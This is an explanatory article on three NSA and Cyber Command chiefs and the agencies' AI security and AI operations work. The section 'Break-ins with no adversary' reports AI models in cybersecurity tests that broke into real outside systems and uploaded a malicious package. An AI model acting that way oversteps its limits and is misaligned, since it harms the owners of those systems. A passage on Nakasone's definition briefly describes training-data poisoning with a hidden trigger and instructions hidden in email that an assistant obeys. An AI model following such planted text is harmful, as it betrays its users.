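# NSA and Cyber Command chiefs Nakasone, Haugh and Hartman on artificial intelligence

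## The office and the three generals who held it

Paul Nakasone, Timothy Haugh and William Hartman are American generals who led the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, one after another, between May 2018 and March 2026. The NSA collects foreign electronic intelligence and helps protect US national security systems. Cyber Command defends military networks and carries out offensive operations in cyberspace. Each held both posts at once, Hartman only in an acting capacity. Nakasone announced the NSA's AI Security Center in 2023 and joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2024. Haugh and Hartman continued AI plans at both organizations.

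### What the NSA and Cyber Command do

The NSA is best known for signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of foreign communications and other electronic signals. It also has a defensive role. According to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, its staff produce the codes that secure American weapons systems, set the protocols US forces use to share information with NATO and other allies, and deploy to hostile areas to support troops. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, but its director reports to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies.

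Cyber Command is much younger than the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) traces it to June 23, 2009, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the merger of a task force that defended military networks with another that attacked foreign ones. It was at first under US Strategic Command. Congress authorized making it a full combatant command in 2016, and the change took effect on May 4, 2018, the day Nakasone took command.

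U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022) divides the command's work into three parts: defending the military's own networks, helping the country withstand cyberattacks, and supporting other commanders' operations. The third part includes orders to "disrupt, degrade, and destroy" an opponent's capabilities. Some of the defensive work happens abroad. In "hunt forward" missions, American teams search a partner country's networks for intruders. The command ran more than two dozen of these in 2025, according to the current chief's written testimony to Congress, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026). Rudd also wrote that the command controls nearly $4 billion of the defense budget.

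### Why one officer leads both

One officer leads both organizations, an arrangement known as the dual hat, and both have their headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. The arrangement began for practical reasons, because the new command needed people, equipment and money that the NSA already had. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the shared leadership as a way to help the command get started.

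The dual hat outlasted that purpose because the two organizations usually need the same information. Before Cyber Command can disable a hacking group's servers, it has to know where they are and how to get in, and NSA analysts may already know. One person leads both intelligence work and military cyber operations, but the two are still legally separate. The NSA director exercises intelligence powers under Title 50 of the US Code, while military cyber operations rest on Title 10.

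The officer who leads both organizations sees much of what foreign governments and hackers are doing. Rudd told Congress that one of Cyber Command's primary sources on cyber threats is collection under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA target the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The same officer commands the forces that can act on this information, and regularly appears before Congress to describe threats and explain what the two organizations need. In his 2025 testimony, Hartman listed AI among his strategic concerns.

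The office has less power over policy than its reach might suggest. A classified presidential policy of 2018 delegated certain powers over cyber operations to the defense secretary, not to the commander. At Rudd's confirmation hearing in January 2026, Senator Angus King asked whether the two organizations should develop an offensive policy to deter attacks. "I don't know if that's my role to have that opinion," Rudd replied, according to Defense One's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026). He described his job as developing options, and King asked whether he was "simply a lever puller". Rudd was a nominee seeking votes and answered cautiously, but his answer describes the chief's formal role fairly well, which is to advise civilian decision-makers and carry out their orders.

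### The succession

Nakasone took over from Admiral Mike Rogers on May 4, 2018. An Army officer, he had run Army Cyber Command since October 2016 and had led Joint Task Force Ares, which ran Cyber Command's online campaign against the Islamic State (NSA, 2018). Earlier he had commanded the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that defends the country against foreign hackers. He retired after 37 years of service.

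Haugh succeeded Nakasone on February 2, 2024. President Joe Biden had nominated him the previous May, but the Senate did not confirm him until December because Senator Tommy Tuberville was blocking military nominations over an unrelated Pentagon policy. Haugh was an Air Force officer who had spent almost his whole career in intelligence and cyber operations. The NSA's *Gen Timothy D. Haugh, USAF* lists his earlier posts as deputy commander of Task Force Ares, commander of the Cyber National Mission Force and deputy commander of Cyber Command. In 2018 he ran the command's joint effort with the NSA against Russian interference in the midterm elections.

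Hartman led both organizations from April 3, 2025, to March 20, 2026, according to the NSA's *LTG William J. Hartman, USA*. He started as an infantry officer, moved into military intelligence and then cyber operations, and served as a senior intelligence officer in the 75th Ranger Regiment. Like Nakasone and Haugh, he had commanded the Cyber National Mission Force. He was Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command when he took over.

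Hartman never got the job permanently. In September 2025, The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan* described him as President Donald Trump's choice, but the White House never sent his nomination to the Senate. The Record later reported, citing anonymous sources, that Hartman had failed to impress key Defense Department leaders, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth backed him. One source suggested that officials who wanted to end the dual hat might also have resisted him, because it would be harder to split the two posts while someone experienced in both held them.

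In December 2025 Trump nominated Joshua Rudd, then deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Rudd came from Army special forces, and several senators questioned his limited direct experience of cyber operations and signals intelligence. The Senate confirmed him by 71 votes to 29 on March 10, 2026 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*). He took up both posts ten days later.

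### The firing of Timothy Haugh

Trump fired Haugh on April 3, 2025, fourteen months into the job. The administration also removed Wendy Noble, his civilian deputy at the NSA, and reassigned her within the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave no reason in its statement the next day. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, only thanked Haugh "for his decades of service to our nation" and wished him and his family well.

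Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with no government post, met Trump in the Oval Office that Wednesday. She confirmed to *The Washington Post* that she had urged him to dismiss Haugh and Noble, according to Lawfare. She wrote on X that the two "have been disloyal to President Trump. That is why they have been fired." She also claimed that Haugh had been hand-picked by General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had fallen out with Trump. Hubenko (2025), in *Trump fires NSA chief, far-right activist takes credit*, noted that she gave no evidence of ties between Haugh and Milley.

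A senior intelligence official and another source also told CBS News that Loomer had played a part in Haugh's firing (*Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*). Two sources in the same article said that Haugh's perceived closeness to Milley had counted against him. Others in Trump's circle had pushed for his removal too. Asked whether Loomer had recommended the firings, Trump neither confirmed nor denied it, saying "sometimes I listen to those recommendations, like I do with everybody" (*NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

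Democrats in Congress condemned the decision at once. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, pointed to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and asked "how does firing him make Americans any safer?" Senator Jack Reed called the dismissals a "priceless gift" to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Representative Jim Himes said he feared that Haugh had been fired for his honesty and respect for the law.

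Some Republicans also objected, in milder terms. Representative Don Bacon, a retired Air Force general, said the firing "sets back our Cyber and Signals Intelligence operations". At a hearing the following week, Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, said the country had too few such leaders and that losing one "without strong justification, is disappointing". Senator Jacky Rosen, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration had not consulted Congress.

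Early reports agreed that Hartman would take over Cyber Command but differed on who would lead the NSA. Breaking Defense's *US Cyber Command, NSA Chief Gen. Timothy Haugh ousted by Trump admin* cited the *Post*'s report that Sheila Thomas, an NSA civilian, would assume Haugh's duties at the agency, and warned that this could separate the two posts in practice. CBS News' source said Hartman would lead the NSA as well. Nakashima, Strobel and Schaffer (2025), in a republished version of the *Post*'s own story, said the same and named Thomas as acting deputy. The NSA's official record shows that Hartman performed the director's duties from April 3, so one officer still led both organizations.

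CBS News, Breaking Defense, Air & Space Forces Magazine and Hubenko all discussed possible motives for Haugh's firing, and none connected it to AI policy. The coverage mentions Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, but as the adviser charged with shrinking the federal workforce. He wrote in March 2025 that the NSA "needs an overhaul" and met Haugh a week later.

### The dispute over the dual hat

Hartman had been acting chief for less than a week when Rounds asked him about the dual-hat arrangement. He testified that it let him move with "the speed and agility and unity of effort that is required" and forced leaders in both organizations to work together, according to Breaking Defense's *Acting CYBERCOM chief says dual-hat NSA role key to ‘speed’ in cyberspace*. A Cyber Command attack on a foreign network may, for instance, expose the NSA's secret access to that network and end its collection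 there. One officer in charge of both organizations can weigh that loss and decide, while two would have to negotiate or take the dispute to their superiors. Rudd made much the same case in 2026, saying that he could "make and execute decisions at the speed of war".

The main official support for having one person lead both organizations is a 2022 study sponsored by the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Haugh said it concluded that defending the country would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the study's sponsors were responsible for the arrangement and the public knows the conclusion largely through the generals who benefited from it. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could commission an independent study from outside both departments.

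Unlike Hartman, critics see a conflict between the purposes of the NSA and Cyber Command. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, said in Nextgov's *Hagel Could Remove One of the NSA Chief's Key Duties* (2013) that intelligence staff aim to learn, while "the war people" aim to win. Intelligence officers want to keep listening to an enemy's communications, but commanders want to cut them. When one person decides, one mission may routinely lose out, and critics disagree about which. Some supporters of a split told Axios that fear of exposing NSA spying holds Cyber Command back from attacks (*How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split*, 2025). Some intelligence officials complain that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, according to The Record.

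The Council on Foreign Relations published a related article about SolarWinds, the 2020 campaign in which hackers reached US government networks through a software supplier. Some critics thought the NSA's work for Cyber Command might have contributed to its failure to spot the intrusion, but the article called an immediate split premature. Other objections are that the two jobs are too big for one person and that a civilian should run the country's largest spy agency.

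Repeated attempts to act on these arguments have failed. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper urged separation at the end of the Obama administration, but Senator John McCain threatened to block any NSA nominee who was not also nominated to lead Cyber Command. Trump appointees tried to make the split in December 2020, but military leaders resisted. By law, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must certify before a split that it would not harm Cyber Command's effectiveness.

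Trump's advisers revived the idea of ending the dual hat before his second term, then dropped it in 2025. One reason, according to The Record's sources, was that officials expected to spend up to three years taking the arrangement apart and another three rebuilding the organizations. In December 2025 Trump signed a defense act that bars the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the Cyber Command chief's authorities, which in effect preserves the dual hat.

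### AI security and AI safety

In September 2026 *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was creating five new organizations, including one for artificial intelligence and one for China. Otto (2026) reports in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* that Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act requires the NSA director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

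That duty concerns AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack, manipulation and theft, usually by an outside adversary. A foreign agency might steal a model or plant corrupted examples in its training data. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems themselves, including harm that no adversary causes. Even a fully secure model can be unsafe if it pursues a task in a way its developers did not intend.

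## Protecting AI systems: Nakasone's AI Security Center

Nakasone announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023, four months before he left office. He defined AI security as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". He also described it as practices for guarding against "digital attacks, theft and damage", according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* (2023).

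### What the definition covers

Nakasone's three verbs also appear in research on attacks against machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, in which a program learns patterns from examples. CPS-VO's *The Challenge of Adversarial Machine Learning* summarizes a Carnegie Mellon University article on how an adversary can force a system to learn, do or reveal the wrong information. Kegelmeyer (2023), in slides from six months before the speech, grouped attacks similarly, under "subvert", "evade" and "reveal". The NSA's page on the center repeats Nakasone's definition but doesn't match the verbs to particular attacks, so the research is the best guide to what he probably meant.

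A system learns the wrong thing when someone tampers with its training data. In one experiment, researchers added doctored pictures to the training set of a program that recognized road signs. The program still read ordinary stop signs correctly, but it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker for a speed limit sign. Testers can easily miss such a flaw because the program behaves normally until the sticker appears. An attacker can also poison a general-purpose model and post it online for others to download and build on.

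An attacker can make an AI system do the wrong thing by manipulating what it sees or reads, without tampering with its training. A pattern painted on a vehicle might cause an image-recognition program to misidentify the vehicle. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant may follow them when its user asks it to summarize the email.

A system reveals the wrong thing when an attacker extracts information from it. For example, someone who can query a model trained on medical records may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Kegelmeyer also included "model stealing," where an attacker asks a model enough questions to build an imitation from its answers.

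Nakasone also raised theft as a concern, saying the country must ensure that "malicious foreign actors can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". The three verbs do not cover every theft, because a spy can copy a model's files from a company's servers without making the model learn or do anything wrong. A rival then has the model without having paid to train it.

### The argument for an NSA center

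Nakasone said the American lead in AI "should not be taken for granted". Adversaries had stolen American intellectual property for decades, he said, and would now "seek to co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). He argued that the NSA should respond because it had "unique talent, expertise, threat insights, and authorities" (quoted in MeriTalk).

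Companies already shared the worry about theft. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, had told House lawmakers that May that it was rethinking how it published its work because of security concerns about China. The claim about corruption was more of a forecast. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023), which quotes Nakasone more fully, has him saying that adversaries were quickly developing their own AI and that "we anticipate they will begin" to look for flaws in American AI. Breaking Defense reported that they were already moving to exploit such flaws.

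His claim about the NSA's expertise is strongest where it concerns foreign hackers. The agency may have intercepted a hacker's communications before a company could see the intrusion in its own network. The government has also designated the NSA to manage the security of its most sensitive systems, and the agency has long-standing ties to defense contractors. But this doesn't mean that the NSA understands a company's model better than the engineers who built it, so his argument is better support for a center that warns companies about attackers than for one that judges their products.

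### How Nakasone set it up

Before the announcement, an internal NSA study named the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* that the NSA and Cyber Command had just finished separate reviews of how they would use AI, and that Nakasone cited a "clear need" to focus on security.

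The new center brought together work the NSA was already doing. Nakasone placed it inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because, he said, AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The Collaboration Center is the part of the NSA that deals most openly with business. It offers free security services to any company with a Defense Department contract, according to the NSA.

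The main tasks Nakasone gave the AI Security Center were to draw on foreign intelligence about threats to AI, develop best practices and evaluation methods, and help companies understand who was trying to steal their intellectual property. Its partners would include industry, national laboratories, universities, other intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and selected foreign governments. He did not say who would run it, how large it would become or when it would be fully operational.

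### An awkward partner

AI companies have reasons to be wary of help from a spy agency whose director also commands cyberattacks. A company that shows the agency a weakness in its product cannot be sure that the agency will help fix it rather than exploit it later. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years before its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017. North Korean hackers then used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals and businesses around the world.

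The NSA replies that experience in attacking systems makes it better at defending them. Its page on the center uses the phrase "hacker mindset", and people who break into systems know what to look for. Nakasone could also point to results. According to The Washington Times, he said that the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and private analysts had stopped Chinese government hackers from breaching a defense industry organization in 2022.

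That example shows that cooperation can work when both sides want to keep the same intruder out, but not what happens when the NSA would gain from leaving a flaw open. A place in the organization chart is weak protection against the agency doing so. The conflict between fixing flaws and exploiting them has since become more concrete. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cited a New York Times report that the agency was testing Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on American military networks and checking whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

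### Guidance and duties under Haugh and Hartman

Haugh kept the center and described its purpose a little more broadly. At a cybersecurity conference in September 2024, he talked about protecting intellectual property and defending models "to ensure that they're being used properly", according to Clark in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. Ensuring proper use could include stopping a paying customer from misusing a model, which is quite different from stopping a foreign spy from stealing it.

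The center's main public products have been guidance documents, written with other American agencies and allied governments. The NSA published the first, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on April 15, 2024. It is for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else. Its advice is to check that a model's files are genuine before using it, restrict access to the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), log its inputs and outputs, and bring in outside testers.

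*AI Data Security* followed on May 22, 2025, under Hartman, and dealt mainly with the "learning" part of Nakasone's definition. It advises organizations to record where their training data came from and to use digital signatures to detect changes. It also warns that many public datasets are only lists of web links, so an attacker can buy an expired web address on a list and replace the original content. Anyone who downloads the dataset later then trains on the attacker's version. The document also covers data drift, in which a model becomes less accurate, even without an attack, because the world no longer resembles its training data.

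On December 3, 2025, the NSA joined American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and others in publishing principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as power plants and water systems. Under the principles, operators should first decide whether they need AI, then make sure that people can oversee it and that the equipment fails safely if the AI goes wrong.

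This advice is all sound, but organizations outside the government are free to ignore it. Little of it seems to depend on secret intelligence, which Nakasone argued was the NSA's special qualification. The center may share more privately with companies it trusts, but outsiders cannot judge that work.

The NSA had a binding duty on AI security before the 2026 defense act required guidance on the subject. In a national security memorandum signed in October 2024, Biden directed the NSA, acting through the center, to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks. The memorandum mattered more than the act for what followed, because it required the center to study the harm models could do to others as well as attacks on the models themselves.

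### Testing the companies' models

Trump greatly expanded this testing role with an executive order on June 2, 2026. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other agencies.

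Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it just before a planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quoted an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote. The NSA applies that label based on a secret test, and may or may not tell the developer the result.

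The order also moved influence away from the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been testing models too. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a report that spy agencies and the department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, the public lost a source of information about dangerous capabilities just as a classified process took over.

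In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies involved or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One noted that "access" could mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to running a model on classified networks. The White House had also told developers that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. That is a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall a model after people have copied it.

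It is unclear how voluntary the testing is in practice. The order forbids a mandatory licensing or approval process. Yet VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The article names none of the models and gives no legal basis for the decisions. Companies may have agreed to each delay, but a firm that depends on the government's goodwill is not entirely free to refuse.

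### Break-ins with no adversary

Several incidents in 2026 challenged Nakasone's definition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their own models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

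The testers had asked the models to hack, but nobody had chosen these victims. No foreign agency had poisoned the training data, planted instructions or stolen anything. In the everyday sense, the models clearly did the wrong thing.

Nakasone's definition, read as a whole, does not cover the break-ins, which belong mainly to AI safety. He spoke of protecting AI systems, but here the owners of the systems that the models entered needed protection. The research behind his three verbs also assumes an adversary who forces the error.

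Security work could still have prevented some of the harm. Cutting a test environment off from the internet is an ordinary precaution, and an outside check might have caught the configuration error. The center's advice on logging and outside testing applies whether the cause is a spy or the model itself. But good isolation only limits what a reckless model can reach. The classified benchmark is also limited, because it measures how well a model can hack and not whether it will stop when it finds signs that the target is real.

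Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) mentioned new hacking incidents involving autonomous AI alongside the White House's decision to exclude open-weight models from testing. If a downloaded model behaved the same way, its developer could not switch it off.

### The 2026 reorganization

The AI and China organizations that Rudd announced to NSA staff in September 2026 are two of five "mission centers" replacing the agency's directorates. The other three cover cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that Rudd had allowed 30 days for the change and that a former official expected the centers to be fully operational by January.

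The same sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, so the future of the AI Security Center was also unclear. It could stay with the cybersecurity staff, in line with Nakasone's reasoning in 2023, or join the new AI organization. A move would bring it closer to the people who build and use the NSA's own AI, but might weaken its ties to outside companies. In November the NSA's website still listed it under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, with Nakasone's definition unchanged. Its name had changed to the Super Intelligence Security Center, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

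In October, Nakasone cautiously approved of the overhaul but warned about staffing. According to his figures, reported by Otto, half of the government's national security workforce is over 50, only 10% is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. The NSA's history is another reason for caution. Many current and former officials regard its last big restructuring, about a decade ago, as a failure that added bureaucratic confusion, and the agency abandoned another attempt that began around the start of Trump's second term.

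### The cryptography request

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged organizations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. AI had made the matter more urgent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies and that eight large technology firms backed its call.

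A day later The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

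While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI, on whose board Nakasone sits, and at Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or said how badly the flaws weakened them.

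The statement published by Anthropic (2026) does not mention the reported request or announce a pause. It argues that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies did restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their most capable models, and withhold their methods. They therefore accepted much of the NSA's concern about theft while defending the research.

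Nakasone had argued in 2023 that the NSA could tell companies about threats they could not see, but in this case the companies informed the NSA. The agency also breaks codes, so a research team working closely with it could give it early knowledge of weaknesses in other people's encryption. But the NSA publicly urged everyone to upgrade, which encouraged its own surveillance targets to close the same weaknesses.

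## Using AI in intelligence and cyber operations

The NSA and Cyber Command also use AI in their own work. Hartman told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that his command was using it for "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control" (*Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman*, 2025). That list covers sifting intercepted data, finding intruders in American military networks and breaking into foreign ones. Depending on the task, an AI mistake may cause an analyst to overlook a message, a defender to disconnect the wrong computer, or an attack to damage a system that wasn't the target.

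### Sifting intercepted data

The NSA collects far more than its staff can read. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. AI can sort this material, flag anomalies and bring together related fragments, work that can now take days or weeks. Imbordino mostly described what analysts would do in the near future.

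People still have to judge what an intercept means and whether to report it, but the software influences that judgment by determining what they see first. If it ranks an important message low, perhaps nobody will read the message or discover the mistake. The agency could estimate how often this happens by having analysts read a random sample of the material the software ranked low.

In January 2026, Hartman listed reducing analysts' workloads among Cyber Command's uses of AI. *Opening Statement of Lieutenant General William Hartman* (Hartman, 2025), his brief remarks to a House subcommittee on May 15, 2025, covered the NSA's code-making and code-breaking but not AI. The omission is weak evidence about the agency's work, since the NSA keeps most of its methods secret.

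### Defending military networks

Hartman was more specific about defense. Chinese hackers often "live off the land", meaning they log in with valid credentials and use a network's own tools. Standard antivirus software struggles to catch them because they may bring no malicious files. Defenders have to look for odd behavior instead, such as a payroll clerk's account searching engineering servers at night. AI can learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from it.

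Hartman told senators on January 28, 2026, that the Army had tested AI for this purpose at Fort Gordon in Georgia and that Cyber Command was considering wider use (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan*, 2026). At an April 2025 hearing, he said that the command had run AI pilots at the edge of the military's network, on the devices within it and on individual computers. He called them "very successful" but gave no error rates. Teams on "hunt forward" missions in partner countries also had large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in their equipment.

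In January Hartman said that AI would not "entirely take the human out of the loop" but would pick out the data analysts most needed to see. But he said the command was also using it to "prioritize and automate defensive actions across large networks". This could mean that software isolates a computer before anyone approves, which is reasonable if staff can easily reconnect the machine but much riskier if a weapons system depends on it. Hartman did not say which actions the software could take alone. In October 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said that Army Cyber Command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

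### Attacking foreign networks

Hartman said least about using AI in attacks. He told senators in April 2025 that Cyber Command had "integrated large language models into our offensive capabilities", and said in January 2026 that AI was improving planning and targeting. He gave no examples, but a language model could help an operator map a foreign network or write code to exploit a flaw. When Senator Mike Rounds asked about "agent-ized" tools, which use AI to carry out several steps on their own, Hartman talked about how the command organizes its software developers and works with small companies.

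He also said that commanders now plan cyberattacks together with conventional force, as they did in the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 2026 operation in Venezuela. He did not say AI played any part in either.

People are still responsible for approving attacks under the classified presidential policy of 2018. Nakasone led Cyber Command when the policy gave it greater freedom to attack, and The Record's *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat* describes him as one of the architects of American cyber offense. Hartman said the policy had increased the command's ability to carry out operations "tenfold". If he is right, waiting for approval once delayed operations more than the hacking itself did. AI may help staff prepare an attack more quickly, but someone still has to decide whether the attack is worth exposing the NSA's secret access to a network.

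### Cyber Command's AI roadmap

The 2023 defense authorization act required Cyber Command to prepare an AI roadmap, and Congress received a briefing on it in early 2024. The command developed the five-year plan with the Defense Department, working closely with the NSA's AI experts. According to Hartman's written statement, the plan aims to provide AI for every type of cyber mission, counter AI threats and help the command adopt the technology. It also covers the people, data and infrastructure required.

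Around the time of the briefing, Cyber Command moved most of its AI task force's headquarters staff to the Cyber National Mission Force and hired more specialists. Hartman explained that the headquarters had a good plan but the command could add more value by putting AI to use. The task force then ran 90-day pilot projects, intending to expand those that worked and drop the rest. Short trials limit the resources spent on projects that fail, but they also favor tools that produce quick results, since a project that needs a year of data may look like a failure after three months.

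Haugh deserves much of the credit for this work. He took command in February 2024, and Hartman had been acting chief for only six days when he described the previous year's pilots to the Senate. In his 2024 testimony, Haugh also previewed CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to improve how the command recruits, trains and equips its specialists. Hartman later made AI central to the plan. Rounds opened the April 2025 hearing by praising the "incredible momentum set by General Haugh".

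Cyber Command requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The second request is nearly 28 times the first, but still small compared with the nearly $3 billion that Hartman said the command controlled in 2025. Both figures are requests, not appropriations, and this budget line may not include all of the command's AI spending.

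Finding people may be harder. In April 2025 Cyber Command had filled only a little over half of its civilian positions, many of them new, and a hiring freeze was keeping out recruits. Its planned advanced training center, which will cover AI among other subjects, is not due to be fully operational until the third quarter of fiscal 2031, about two years after the five-year roadmap ends. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand complained about the wait, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, replied that the date was for the full curriculum across the whole force and that officials wanted some quicker results from early pilots.

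### The DeepSeek question

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable AI model that anyone could download. Rounds said at the April hearing that competitive advantage would now be measured in "weeks and months, not years". He asked Hartman what Cyber Command had done to speed up the roadmap since R1 and what it needed to succeed. The exchange appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

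In his answer, Hartman cited the staff move, the pilots and a program with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to get new tools to operators. Most of this had started before R1, and he named no step the command had taken in response to R1. The only need he mentioned for the command was long-term funding. He admitted that officials were "alarmed by the DeepSeek model" but said that the United States "builds the best software in the world" and would stay ahead by working with private industry.

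American companies' lead is useful to Cyber Command, which can buy their products rather than develop its own. But the lead does not help an operator who cannot use the better models on a military network, or stop a foreign hacker from using a weaker model that is good enough for the job. Hartman was more cautious in his written statement the following month, writing that there was "no inherent obstacle" to adversaries using AI as the command did, "or even more".

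In January 2026 Gillibrand asked Hartman how access to H200s, which are advanced AI chips, would affect Chinese companies' ability to help target the American military and critical infrastructure. China had reportedly just allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import the chips. Hartman said he had not studied the question and would get back to her. Cyber Command doesn't decide chip exports, but assessing their effect on the threat is part of its job, and Hartman had described the alarm over DeepSeek nine months earlier.

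### From pilots to daily use

Hartman said in the same January hearing that Cyber Command was "no longer piloting AI for learning" and was already using it for missions. He added that its chief AI officer now reported directly to him, and that the command would buy commercial AI where possible and build its own only when it needed classified or specialized tools.

Eight months later, current and former officials told Matishak they were unsure where the command's AI work was centered. Pilots and other projects were scattered across the organization. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one command official said anonymously. Several sources wanted the new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, to bring the work together. Green had just replaced Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the first to hold the job.

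Hartman's claim and the officials' complaint can both be true, because a unit can use an AI tool every day that no other unit has. But units that build their own tools duplicate each other's work, and a unit that discovers a fault may not know whom to warn. The roadmap's pilots were supposed to be either expanded or cancelled, and the command seems to have been better at starting pilots than at spreading the successful ones. The larger budget request could help, but only if Green has enough authority to make units share their tools. Hartman gave the senators no figures for intrusions caught or hours saved with AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tools have achieved.

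### What 29 minutes does to the old rule

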